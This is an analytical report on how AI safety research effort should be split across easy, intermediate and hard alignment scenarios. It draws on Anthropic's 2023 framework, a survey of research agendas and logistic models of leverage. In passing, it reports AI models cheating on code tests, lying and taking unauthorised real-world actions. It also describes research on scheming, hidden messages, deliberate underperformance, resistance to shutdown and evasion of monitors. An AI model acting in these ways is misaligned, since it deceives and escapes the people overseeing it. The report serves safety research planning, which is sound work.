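# How safety research should divide effort between pessimistic and optimistic scenarios

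## What does dividing effort between scenarios mean?

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The field has a limited number of researchers, and they don't know how hard its central problem is. If the problem is mild, the most useful work may be improving methods that companies already use. If it is severe, those methods will fail, and the useful work may be slow, speculative research that would have been a waste of time in the milder case. If no method can work, the useful work is gathering evidence strong enough to persuade governments to stop AI development. A year a researcher spends on one of these is a year not spent on the others, so people have to choose how to divide the effort before they know which scenario is real.

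A scenario is a description of one way the future could go, used for planning and not meant as a forecast. Within a set of scenarios, the worst case is the most harmful one the planner considers, the best case is the most favourable, and the modal case is the most likely. The modal case may still be improbable. For example, among ten scenarios it might have a 15% chance. A research agenda's target case is the degree of difficulty that its designers intend it to handle.

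The difficulty is mostly that of AI alignment, which *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes as getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. Engineers train a modern AI model by repeating a simple adjustment an enormous number of times, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and then find out by experiment what they have made. A model that behaves well in the situations it met in training may behave differently in new ones, and Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, considers this problem of generalization the fundamental challenge. Small failures are common. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes an earlier model that habitually cheated on the test cases for its code, and another that often lied. Larger failures have begun to occur. Fortune (2026) reported that models under internal test at two leading companies had taken unauthorised actions in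 the outside world. People can correct such behaviour as long as they can recognise it, but alignment becomes far harder once the model is more capable than they are, because they can't spot its bad behaviour any more than a chess novice can spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

That chess comparison comes from *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement of strategy by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic wrote that building safe advanced AI could be anything from very easy to impossible, and divided that range into three scenarios.

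In the optimistic scenarios, safety failures carry very little risk of catastrophe because techniques that existed in 2023 are already largely sufficient. Anthropic named two such techniques, reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. In the second, an AI does much of the rating against a written list of principles. Deliberate misuse, widespread automation and shifts in power between countries could still cause harm. Anthropic's alignment work would mainly bring forward the benefits of AI and reduce some near-term harms, and the company might shift some effort to helping policymakers.

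In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, and avoiding it is achievable but takes substantial scientific and engineering effort. Anthropic saw its main contribution in these scenarios as identifying the dangers, and finding and spreading safe ways to train powerful systems. At the "medium-easy" end, it expected to make a lot of progress by repeatedly improving methods like Constitutional AI. At the "medium-hard" end, its best hope was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network into algorithms that a person can understand.

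In pessimistic scenarios, the safety problem is essentially unsolvable. People cannot control a system broadly more capable than themselves, or dictate its values, so they must not build one. Anthropic's job would then be to collect evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent disaster and to warn the world. In a "near-pessimistic" variant, the world would halt AI progress while it put its collective effort into safety research. Pessimistic scenarios may look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, so the company wrote that it should always assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not.

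Safety research matters most in intermediate scenarios, where the outcome depends on how much good work gets done. If safety is easy, catastrophic failures are unlikely whatever any one laboratory does, and if it is impossible, there are no better techniques to find. Anthropic still planned for every scenario. Under what it called a portfolio approach, it would develop both better techniques for making AI safe and better ways of telling how safe a system is, since both would have some use in each scenario. In an intermediate scenario, the techniques may avert a catastrophe. In a pessimistic one, their failure would be evidence that safety is insoluble, and the measurements might convince outsiders of this. That last use is less dependable than the others, because such evidence helps only if governments and rival companies act on it.

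Anthropic attached no probabilities to the three scenarios. When readers asked for them, a staff member replied that views inside the company averaged out to a roughly even spread, because there was little evidence in any direction, and that a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario would be terrifying enough. The staff member also said that research at that time leaned towards the easier scenarios. Gains there seemed to take less effort, and a project might, for instance, raise the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 30%. Researchers also had to develop the simple methods before anyone could study how they fail.

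For pessimistic scenarios, the staff member said, the first aim was just to recognise one. Interpretability was the deliberate bet, with a high risk of not succeeding in time. In other projects, researchers produced dangerous tendencies on purpose in models too weak to do harm, in order to study those tendencies. They also looked for models that try to deceive before they become good at it. The staff member called these preliminary attempts and expected more of them.

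One reader objected that the scenarios call for conflicting actions. An investor can hold both shares and bonds because neither damages the other. But Anthropic builds the most capable models it can because it held that serious safety research needs the most capable models in existence. If alignment is easy, this does little harm. If alignment is nearly impossible, building them is itself the danger, and good research elsewhere in the portfolio does not cancel it. The reader added that a company with an even spread of probabilities can justify nearly any action by pointing to whichever scenario suits it. Anthropic had acknowledged the trade-off in 2023, writing that safety research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology and that too much caution would leave careful researchers far behind, but acknowledging the trade-off does not resolve it. The objection is strong against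 treating the decision to build models as one more holding in a portfolio. It is much weaker against dividing researchers' time, since most projects that suit one scenario are useless rather than harmful in another.

These views date from 2023, and opinion has since shifted, though not in one direction. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, used a scale drawn up by his Anthropic colleague Chris Olah, on which alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, the Apollo programme, or P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science. He judged current models to be mostly well aligned, but saw little evidence so far to rule out an Apollo-sized problem. Two months later Leike, also at Anthropic, wrote that he had never been more optimistic, but warned that the field was still working "on easy mode" because people can read and check what the models do. By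 September 2026 Pachocki believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast.

### Three meanings of "pessimistic"

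Anthropic sorted its scenarios by how hard it is to make AI safe. People also use "pessimistic" to mean that they expect great harm, little time before powerful systems arrive, or little political will to deal with those systems.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies will not achieve it without regulation, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026). The same article cites Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, who has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% given international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Both men worry largely about the conditions surrounding the technical problem, such as regulation and coordination. A scenario can change these conditions while keeping the technical problem the same. In AI Futures Project's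 *AI 2040* (2026), decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, giving researchers ten more years to solve the same problem. Difficulty and harm can also move in opposite directions. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models that have become better aligned as they have grown more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

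Confusing these meanings can misdirect funding. Suppose a foundation learns that alignment research matters less in Anthropic's optimistic scenarios, and takes "optimistic" to mean that everything turns out well rather than that alignment is easy. If it stops funding work on those scenarios, it will drop its grants on misuse and on the balance of power between states along with its alignment projects. But those are the main remaining dangers if alignment is easy, and Anthropic had considered moving its own effort towards them in that case. One way to avoid this mistake is to score the dimensions separately, as the UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) does by rating each future on six axes. One of its scenarios combines high capability and substantial growth with widespread job losses and weak results on security and cooperation, which a single grade from good to bad could not convey.

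Difficulty is usually what matters in arguments about research priorities, and there "pessimistic" and "optimistic" are most useful when defined relative to a planner's expectations. A pessimistic scenario is then one in which making AI safe is harder than the planner expects, and an optimistic scenario is one in which it is easier. If making AI safe is as hard as the Apollo program, that is a pessimistic scenario for someone who expects it to be as hard as building the steam engine, and an optimistic one for someone who expects it to be as hard as solving P versus NP. Anthropic instead uses the labels for fixed levels of difficulty.

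### Belief and focus

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) separates the question of when people should believe that things will go badly from the question of when they should focus their efforts on the worlds where things do. Shlegeris credits this distinction to the researcher Mary Phuong. Evidence about the world settles the first question, but the second also depends on leverage, meaning how much a unit of effort improves the outcome if a given scenario turns out to be true.

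The scenario people plan for can be very different from the one they expect. When cryptographers design a way to communicate in private, they assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they don't believe this of ordinary internet traffic. They do this because a method that works under that harsh assumption will also work under milder ones, while the reverse may not be true.

The same point applies to research, as an invented example shows. A planner thinks there is a 60% chance that alignment is moderately hard and a 10% chance that it is very hard. A year of work would raise the chance of success by half a percentage point in the first scenario and by five points in the second. Multiplying each scenario's probability by this increase, or leverage, gives an expected gain of 0.3 points from working on the moderate scenario and 0.5 from working on the very hard one. The planner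 should therefore spend the year on the very hard scenario, while still considering it unlikely. Counting each scenario by that product is called weighting. Planning as though one scenario were certain is called conditioning on it, and is cruder because it ignores the probabilities.

"That is far-fetched" is a good objection to someone who predicts a disaster, but a researcher who has only chosen to work on the disaster can agree and carry on, provided the leverage is high enough to make up for the low odds. Outsiders also can't infer from a large number of papers on deceptive AI that the researchers expect to encounter it. After sketching a much happier future, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) asks readers to imagine that the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly, then looks for the paths that could have led there. People can also focus on a hopeful scenario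 without predicting it. The AI Futures Project calls its scenario a recommendation and not a prediction, though one "plausible enough to aim for".

### Who is deciding

Even people who agree on every probability may divide effort differently, because they control different things. A researcher has one career and a particular set of skills, and can seldom work on several agendas at once, so her choice is close to all or nothing. Transformer reported that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

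A laboratory can spread its staff over several agendas, but it must also decide whether to train and release the models they study. Two laboratories reached different answers within days of each other in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI slowed the release of a model that it thought might pose critical cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause if the safeguards it had laid out were followed. A laboratory's effort also depends on tools, not only headcount. In an informal poll that Leike mentions, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

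Funders can support more than one agenda, and they can pay for work that no company has a commercial reason to do. Their beliefs can still change a lot. Transformer reported that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. A funder that adjusted its grants to match a revision of that size could redirect several teams at once, but it could not tell from the lower estimate alone which of the remaining dangers its money could reduce.

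No one decides how a whole field divides its effort. The division results from the separate choices of researchers, laboratories and funders, and choices that are individually sensible can add up to a poor division. If every newcomer picks the scenario where one more person would help most today, that scenario may be crowded by next year while another has no one working on it. A field that ought to put a fifth of its effort into the hardest cases can have one person in five work only on those cases while the others ignore them, instead of having everyone spend one day a week on them.

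## How is AI safety research divided now?

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by Arb Research, is the most detailed public survey of the field. It covers technical work from the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts it into research agendas, meaning groups of projects with similar methods, aims or leaders. For most agendas, the reviewers also recorded their best guess at the target case.

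One classification of safety research used three main labels. "Average" work is for fairly favorable conditions, in which a model's written reasoning accurately reflects how it reached its answer, its goals are short-term, and it can't easily deceive people without practice. "Worst-case" work is for conditions in which models commonly seek power, deceive people at the first attempt, hide messages in ordinary text and interfere with their own training. "Pessimistic" work is for conditions between those two.

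### The count of target cases

Of the 69 agendas the reviewers labeled, they called 20 average, 19 pessimistic, 18 worst-case, 12 mixed or varying, and none optimistic. The table adds two measures of size: the sum of the review's staff estimates and the number of papers, posts and tools the review lists. Staff are counted in full-time equivalents, each equal to one person's full working time.

| Target case | Agendas | Full-time equivalents | Listed outputs | Examples |
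|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0 | – | – | – |
| Average | 20 | 1,053 to 1,670 or more | 327 | Post-training; monitoring of written reasoning |
| Pessimistic | 19 | 228 to 664 | 166 | Tests for scheming; lie detectors |
| Worst-case | 18 | 234 to 698 | 175 | AI control; reverse engineering of networks |
| Mixed or varies | 12 | 127 to 340 | 104 | Pragmatic interpretability; tools for aligning groups of AIs |
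| No label of its own | 6 | Included under average | Included under average | Inoculation prompting; steering a model while it runs |

Post-training, which the review calls "iterative alignment", adjusts a model after its initial training so that it gives better answers. The six entries without a label are types of post-training or closely related to it. Tests for scheming check whether a model is pretending to be aligned while pursuing goals of its own. Researchers working on AI control assume that a model is trying to get round its safeguards, and look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway.

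Although the first row is empty, the 20 average agendas are aimed at the easiest part of the range, and the pessimistic ones at the middle. The definition given above for "average" is the one the review's key gives for "optimistic-case", a label that none of its entries use. The previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), did use "optimistic" in its entries. The reviewers explained in a footnote there that they took the scheme from the researcher Richard Ngo, who calls the same category "average-case". They seem to have since switched to Ngo's word without updating the key.

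These labels don't match Anthropic's three scenarios either. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, no technique works, while even the survey's worst-case agendas are attempts to find one that does. The survey has no separate label for collecting evidence that alignment is impossible.

### Staff, papers and money

There are 37 pessimistic or worst-case agendas and 20 average ones, but the average agendas have between half and two-thirds of the summed staff. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on post-training alone, which is more than the low-end total for all the pessimistic and worst-case agendas together (462).

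An agenda can be any size. The reviewers count post-training at every major company as one agenda. They also count the learning-theoretic agenda as one, though it has a staff of three working on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Of the 16 worst-case agendas with a staff estimate, seven have at most ten people, compared with one of the 18 average agendas with an estimate. Splitting related work into separate agendas also inflates the count for harder scenarios. For example, tests for deception, scheming, hidden messages, deliberate underperformance and awareness of being tested are five separate agendas, though they overlap heavily.

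The staff totals are rough. Many people appear under more than one agenda, five agendas have no estimate, and several of the largest have only a minimum. The post-training figure is the most doubtful, because the reviewers say it is more than 500 only "in some sense". Post-training teams also make products more pleasant and useful, and no one outside the companies can tell how much of their time counts as safety work. Similarly, the 2024 edition listed 80 safety systems staff at OpenAI but noted that this included many people working to prevent offensive language and copyright violations.

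The answer therefore depends largely on whether post-training counts as safety research. Without it, average agendas have 41–48% of the remaining staff and the two harder categories together have 40–47%, nearly an even split. People who exclude post-training as mostly product development will see a field that takes hard scenarios seriously, while those who include it will see one that relies mainly on alignment being easy.

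Published work falls between those two pictures. Average-case agendas account for 42% of the roughly 770 outputs that the review lists by agenda, and the pessimistic and worst-case agendas together account for 44%. Post-training and related agendas produced only 43 outputs (6%), although they have at least 15% of the summed staff even using the upper estimate for every other agenda. The largest single group, with 57 outputs, is red-teaming, in which researchers attack current models to find their weaknesses. Paper counts are a poor measure of effort inside companies, which don't need to publish most of their work.

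Governments and charities have mainly funded research aimed at the harder scenarios, at least according to the latest figures broken down by agenda. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* recorded publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024, which adds up to at least $51 million for pessimistic agendas, $22 million for worst-case ones and $3 million for optimistic ones. About $44 million of the $51 million was for three programmes, the British and American AI safety institutes and a grant scheme run by the US National Science Foundation with the foundation Open Philanthropy. The totals leave out several large areas, such as interpretability, for which the reviewers could only guess at "millions".

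These figures also leave out what companies spend on their own staff, which is probably the largest sum. The 2024 edition lists $4 billion of funding for Anthropic and gives the share spent on safety as unknown. The pattern still makes sense, because companies can't sell a model without post-training and so pay for it themselves, which gives an outside funder little reason to pay for more. The 2025 edition doesn't compile funding figures, so it can't show whether the pattern has lasted.

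### Changes since 2024

The two editions seem to show the field becoming much more hopeful. In 2024 the reviewers labelled 29 of 56 agendas pessimistic, 12 worst-case and seven optimistic, placed three across two labels, and marked five as mixed or varying. A year later the optimistic share had risen from 13% to 29%, and the pessimistic share had fallen from 52% to 28%.

Much of that change came from how the reviewers classified the work rather than from what researchers did. The reviewers moved several existing lines of work from pessimistic to average, including red-teaming, activation engineering (changing a model's internal activity to steer its answers) and sparse autoencoders (tools for breaking that activity into parts a person can interpret). They moved others the opposite way, such as the study of how structures form inside a network during training, which went from pessimistic to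 worst-case. They also reorganised the list, so that most 2025 entries are types of method, whereas many 2024 entries were organisations such as Apollo Research and the UK AI Safety Institute.

The staff estimates are no better as a guide to trends. The figure for post-training fell from more than 1,000 to more than 500 in a year when, by the reviewers' estimate, the field was growing by about 20% annually. It is very unlikely that half of the companies' post-training staff left. The two editions can still indicate roughly where effort lies.

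### How far to trust the labels

The reviewers call their survey shallow because they aren't specialists in most of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. They asked 50 technical researchers to look over the parts they knew, but the target cases are still the reviewers' guesses, and some researchers have disagreed with them. In 2024 Alex Altair, who works on mathematical theories of agency, wrote that his agenda was "definitely not worst-case" and closer to pessimistic. The reviewers changed the label, but in 2025 they listed him under agent foundations, which they labelled worst-case. Another researcher, who works on using AI to help people coordinate, objected to the label "optimistic" because he intended his work for every level of difficulty.

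That second objection applies to many of the labels. Work designed for one level of difficulty may also help at another. The reviewers label monitoring written reasoning as average because it depends on the reasoning being honest, yet they also say it might help against a superintelligence that fools its supervisors, hacks its monitoring software or escapes. People working on agendas labelled average may therefore still contribute if alignment turns out to be hard.

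The word "average" can mislead in another way. In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo contrasts most machine-learning research, which improves how models perform on average, with alignment research, which mainly tries to prevent their worst misbehaviour, even if it is very rare. The survey's labels describe how hard alignment is, not how often a model fails. The reviewers put red-teaming in the average category, for example, even though it searches for rare failures.

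The list of outputs has errors too. AE Studio, a consultancy that funds its own alignment research, reported that the three outputs listed for it had working links but invented titles, and that the link to a critique of its work led to a placeholder address. Three entries out of 770 don't affect the totals, but the reviewers used language models to extract and sort some of the material, so there could be similar mistakes elsewhere.

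The largest gap is in the survey's coverage, which leaves out policy, strategy, most work on misuse, and resilience (society's ability to withstand harm from AI). The survey also relies on public information and, by its own account, mostly captures work on problems already clear enough to write papers about. Early, speculative research is therefore underrepresented, and so is most work on slowing or stopping AI development. Both matter more if alignment is very hard, so the survey probably understates the effort going into the hardest scenarios, though nobody has measured by how much.

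Sorting the same agendas by the problems they address shows where technical work is thin. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches agendas to 13 problems that a solution to alignment might have to overcome, often matching one agenda to several. It lists 29 agendas that could help with goals that fail to carry over to new situations, and 26 that could help with a superintelligence that fools its supervisors. Only six address the tendency of an AI with a goal to resist being shut down or changed. Three address the danger that someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first, and none address the danger that a plan for preventing catastrophe would be too complicated for people to check. Some of these gaps reflect the survey's omission of policy work, but resistance to shutdown is a technical problem within its scope.

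### A pragmatic turn in interpretability

Some researchers have moved away from trying to fully reverse engineer networks, which is one of the field's main approaches to hard scenarios. They work on specific safety problems with simpler tools, such as probes that test for a particular concept in a model's internal activity. The survey calls this pragmatic interpretability, and its appeal is that it could quickly produce ways to monitor and control models.

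In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described how his team at Google DeepMind had turned to problems that researchers can test on today's models. He was influenced in part by Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested. The team had also deprioritized sparse autoencoders after they performed poorly on practical tasks.

Anthropic's 2023 bet on interpretability was aimed at harder scenarios. The hope was that fully explaining a network would let people predict a model's behavior in untested situations and detect any deception. Arb Research accordingly labels reverse engineering as worst-case, and estimates that it has 100–200 full-time equivalents, by far the most of any worst-case agenda. Arb Research labels pragmatic interpretability as mixed and the use of internal activity to monitor models as pessimistic, a less extreme category than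 worst-case. If half of the people in reverse engineering moved to monitoring, the worst-case total would fall from 234–698 to 184–598. Arb's survey doesn't report how many people have made this move.

How much this sets back work on the hardest cases depends on whether the original project would have succeeded in time. A monitor that catches most bad intentions is very useful against a model that hides them poorly, but much less useful against one that has learned what the monitor looks for. Only something close to a full explanation of how models work would help against the second kind, and only if it were finished before such models arrive.

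## Where does extra effort change the outcome most?

So far, this report has used only invented numbers for leverage. A standard argument is that leverage can be derived from the chance of success, and that effort matters most where success and failure are about equally likely.

### The logistic argument

Suppose success depends on the difference between how much progress researchers have made and how hard the problem is. If progress is far ahead of difficulty, success is nearly certain, and if it is far behind, failure is. Between these extremes the chance of success climbs along an S-shaped curve. The usual choice for that curve is the logistic function:

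*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − progress))

Here *p* is the chance of success and e is a constant, about 2.718. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, equals progress minus difficulty, so one unit of progress always adds one unit of log-odds.

The effect on *p* itself, the chance of success, is largest when *p* is 50%. The slope of the curve is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.0475 at 5% or 95%, and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. The same small advance therefore raises the chance of success about five times as much at 50% as at 5% or 95%, and about 25 times as much as at 1% or 99%.

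*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes the point through a dialogue about a company that wants to build trading drones and has given no thought to security. An expert puts the odds against the drones being secure at a million to one. Her advice might multiply the odds of success by five, which would still leave them at 200,000 to one against, so she doesn't think it worth giving. She would consider helping a project with a 15% chance of success. Multiplying that project's odds by five would raise its chance to 47%.

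In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris concluded that people who put the chance of catastrophe below 50% should aim at scenarios worse than they expect, because those are closer to the steep part of the curve, while people who put it above 50% should aim at scenarios better than they expect. Two researchers who disagree completely about the odds could thus work on the same scenario, which is worse than one expects and better than the other expects. Other reasons for worst-case thinking, such as facing an adversary, don't switch to favoring better scenarios when the chance of catastrophe passes 50%.

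### Dividing effort among three scenarios

A planner can use the curve to work out how to divide her effort. Suppose she considers an easy scenario with a 95% chance of success, a medium one with 50% and a hard one with 5%. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* groups difficulty levels similarly but doesn't assign them chances of success. In its easy group, careful use of human feedback is enough. In its medium group, models learn to behave well when they might be caught and badly when they won't be. In its hard group, methods that work on weaker models fail on stronger ones, and there may be no second attempt.

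The planner also has a credence, or degree of belief, in each scenario. Suppose each scenario needs its own kind of research, and effort *x* on that research raises the log-odds of success in that scenario by *k* ln *x*. The number *k* measures how readily effort turns into progress and is the same for all three scenarios. Returns diminish because progress grows with the natural logarithm, ln, of effort. Each doubling of effort adds the same amount of progress, so the second thousand hours add as much as the next two thousand.

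In the best division, the last hour spent on each scenario adds the same amount to the overall chance of success. Otherwise, moving an hour to the scenario where it adds more would raise that chance. For a scenario with credence *q*, an extra unit of effort adds *q* × *p*(1 − *p*) × *k*/*x*. This amount is the same for every scenario when effort *x* is proportional to *q* × *p*(1 − *p*), the credence times the slope of the curve. The table applies this rule to a balanced planner and to a pessimist.

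| Scenario | Chance of success | Slope, *p*(1 − *p*) | Balanced planner's credence | Balanced planner's effort | Pessimist's credence | Pessimist's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 0.0475 | 30% | 11% | 10% | 5% |
| Middling | 50% | 0.25 | 40% | 78% | 20% | 57% |
| Hard | 5% | 0.0475 | 30% | 11% | 70% | 38% |

The shares are approximate because they are calculated as if each chance of success were fixed, although effort changes it slightly. The pessimist puts the overall chance of success at 23% and thinks the hard scenario is three and a half times as likely as the middling one. She still gives the middling scenario more than half her effort, as Shlegeris's corollary would suggest, but she also gives the hard one over a third, which the corollary alone would not suggest.

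### Weighting and conditioning

Suppose the balanced planner conditioned on the middling scenario, spending 98% of her effort on it and 1% on each of the others. Under the assumptions above, she could get the same benefit with 30% less effort by dividing it well. A pessimist who made the same choice could get the same benefit with less than a third of the effort. Conditioning is a tolerable shortcut only when the scenario with the most leverage is also fairly likely.

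Getting the credences wrong does less harm than ignoring them. If the pessimist's beliefs are correct but she uses the balanced planner's division, she loses the equivalent of about 22% of her budget. So a planner with only rough credences can still gain from weighting by them.

Difficulty is a matter of degree. Extra effort has the most leverage at the level of difficulty where the chance of success is 50%, but a planner may think that level so unlikely that she should work on an easier one. Suppose her best guess about difficulty implies an 88% chance of success, and her uncertainty forms a bell curve around that guess. If the standard deviation is one unit of log-odds, the most valuable level to work on is one with an 80% chance of success. If it is two units, the figure falls to 66%. She should therefore aim at conditions worse than she expects, by a larger margin the more unsure she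 is.

Weighting a project's benefit by the probability of the scenario also lets planners compare it with the project's downsides. If a project would raise the chance of success by ten percentage points in a scenario with a 5% probability, its overall benefit is half a percentage point. A planner who assumes the scenario will happen counts the full ten, and may accept twenty times more expense, reputational damage or delay to other work than the project justifies. A planner who repeats this mistake with several lucky assumptions ends up planning for a future that almost certainly won't occur.

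Some effort on apparently hopeless scenarios is also useful because the planner may have misjudged them. If a new tool makes a scenario with a 10% probability tractable, that scenario may deserve more effort than one with a 5% probability that she has worked on for years. She is more likely to notice this change if someone has kept working on the 10% scenario.

### Do returns diminish?

The division in the table depends on diminishing returns. If every hour added the same amount of log-odds, the planner should spend all her time on the middling scenario until its chance of success reached the flatter part of the curve.

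We have reason to expect diminishing returns even when a problem is solved all at once. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* considers problems that remain completely unsolved until total effort reaches some threshold. If researchers know the threshold, effort short of it is wasted. But they often don't know it even to the nearest factor of ten, so their estimated chance of success rises gradually with effort. As an approximation, they can treat the threshold as equally likely to fall within any doubling of effort across a plausible range.

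For example, suppose a problem might take anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000 researcher-years. On this approximation, the second thousand researcher-years add 15 percentage points to the chance of success, and so do the last fifty thousand. The approximation fails if researchers know that a large part of the work is unavoidable. If a method needs a thousand researcher-years of routine work plus an insight of unknown difficulty, it can't succeed until the routine work is done. The approximation also assumes that the problem is soluble. If there is only a 50% chance that it is, the expected benefit of working on it is halved.

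Diminishing returns also mean that an extra hour of work on a scenario adds most before the chance of success reaches 50%. A unit of progress adds most at 50%, but each unit takes more effort than the last. If *k* is 2, an extra hour adds most when the chance of success is 25%, and if *k* is 1 or less, the first hour adds most. Research on a hard scenario can therefore be worth starting long before success looks likely. Among scenarios that have the same *k* and have received equal effort, *p*(1 − *p*) still gives the correct ranking.

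*Increasing returns to effort are common*, a memo by the head of the charity Lightcone Infrastructure, gives two main causes. In a winner-takes-all contest, a team in second place gets nothing, so the improvement that moves it into first place is worth more than all the earlier ones. The time spent on coordination also grows roughly with the square of a team's size. If everyone in a team spends half an hour a week keeping up with each colleague, an eightieth member takes up about 40 hours a week of the others' time, as much as that person works. One person working full time can therefore achieve more than two people working half time.

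This is a reason for individual researchers to specialise, but not for a field to put everyone on one scenario, because the same need to coordinate makes each addition to a large team less useful. The memo also lists cases where returns diminish, including work on something that isn't the project's bottleneck. A sensible division might have several teams, each committed to a single agenda and large enough to finish it.

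The calculation also covers only one moment, but research produces information as it goes. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models someone who thinks up approaches of unknown quality and divides a fixed budget of effort among them without knowing how hard the problem is. A year without success may then mean that the problem is hard or merely that the approach was bad. These explanations call for different divisions of effort the following year, so planners should expect to revise how they divide it.

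### A curve with a different peak

The success curve need not be logistic. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among building more capable models, making them safer and serving customers. Each month of a dangerous period has some hazard, meaning the risk that people permanently lose control of AI. Safety research reduces every later month's hazard by the same proportion. If the hazards add up to *H*, the risk of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−*H*).

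With this formula, a given proportional cut in hazard lowers the risk most when the risk is 63%, rather than 50%. Gan considered a policy that roughly halves the total hazard by moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in the period. The policy would lower a 75% risk to 51% and a 25% risk to 14%. On a logistic curve, halving the odds of catastrophe would lower the same risks to 60% and 14%, so the choice of curve makes a large difference only to a pessimist.

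The choice of curve can even reverse the division of effort. If effort reduces hazard in the same way that it was assumed above to raise log-odds, the pessimist in the table should give 59% of her effort to the hard scenario, up from 38%, and the balanced planner should give it 23%, up from 11%. Which curve is better depends on how catastrophe would come about. Gan's curve suits a danger that recurs every month and that safety work makes rarer, while the logistic curve suits a single test that researchers pass if they have made enough progress by then. Gan's starting risks are judgements taken from a scenario, so the figures illustrate how the model works but don't help decide between the curves.

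### Unequal progress

The most fragile assumption is that effort turns into progress equally easily in every scenario. The balanced planner should put seven times as much effort into the middling scenario as into the hard one. If *k* were seven times larger in the hard scenario, the two should receive equal effort. If it were ten times larger, the hard scenario should receive over half of the total.

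Cotton-Barratt estimates the benefit of extra research as *kB*/*z*, where *k* measures tractability, *B* is the value of a solution and *z* is the effort already spent. He finds that *k* usually matters less than *B* or *z*. In his simplest model, *k* is 0.11 if there is an even chance of success by the time total effort has grown a hundredfold, and 0.07 if that chance requires a thousandfold increase. Needing ten times as much total effort therefore lowers the estimated benefit by only about a third. But he adds that *k* can be close to zero if a problem is probably impossible or certainly can't be solved soon.

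*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* suggests that tractability varies by two or three orders of magnitude among the problems people usually analyse. Although that range is narrow for comparing causes such as malaria and nuclear fusion, it is much wider than the fivefold difference in slope, *p*(1 − *p*), between a 50% and a 5% chance of success. Scenarios within a single field may differ less in tractability than whole causes do, but they would have to differ much less before a planner could safely rely on *p*(1 − *p*) alone.

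*k* may be lower in hard scenarios. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, which ranks alignment techniques by the hardest conditions they could handle, argues that progress gets slower towards the difficult end. Companies already use human feedback, but there seems to be little hope of replacing deep learning with something fundamentally safer. However, neglect could make extra effort more productive, since early work in an area with few people may yield easy discoveries. The logarithm already accounts for this, so a planner who also raises *k* because an area is neglected will count the same advantage twice.

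### Work that affects several scenarios

The three-scenario example also assigns each scenario its own research, but much real work helps in more than one scenario. *Ten Levels* treats progress as cumulative. For instance, scalable oversight uses AIs to help people supervise tasks they couldn't check unaided, and those AIs will probably have been trained with human feedback. Improving human feedback can therefore help in harder scenarios, though it isn't enough there.

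A planner can value such work by adding up its benefits across scenarios, weighting each by credence times slope. For example, a specialised project might add 0.1 units of log-odds in the middling scenario, while a general one adds 0.08 in all three. For the balanced planner they are almost equally good, raising the overall chance of success by 1.00 and 1.03 percentage points respectively. For the pessimist, the general project is 40% better. Broadly useful work is most attractive to people who think the highest-leverage scenario is unlikely.

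The same calculation can include harm. A technique that is too weak for the true level of difficulty may hide a model's bad behaviour while making the model more useful and easier to sell. Suppose a project adds 0.1 units of log-odds in the middling scenario and removes 0.1 in the hard one. The balanced planner should deduct 14% from the project's value, and the pessimist should deduct two-thirds. People can therefore agree on everything that work on human feedback does and still disagree about its net value, which explains much of the disagreement over whether it counts as safety research.

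According to *Ten Levels*, Chris Olah responds to the uncertainty by supporting any method beyond the "present margin of safety research", meaning work that reduces risk in some scenario and that nobody would otherwise do. This rule is sensible for methods that are at worst useless, but it doesn't account for the harm that other methods could do. *Ten Levels* itself asks whether the rule is correct.

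### Log-odds or probability?

Some people prefer to measure progress in log-odds rather than probability. An advance that doubles the odds of success raises an optimist's estimate from 80% to 89% and a pessimist's from 1% to 2%. In percentage points they seem to disagree about the value of the research, but they agree on how much it helped and differ only on how much remains to be done. Using log-odds separates those two questions and lets people who expect failure recognise useful work even when the change in probability would round to nothing.

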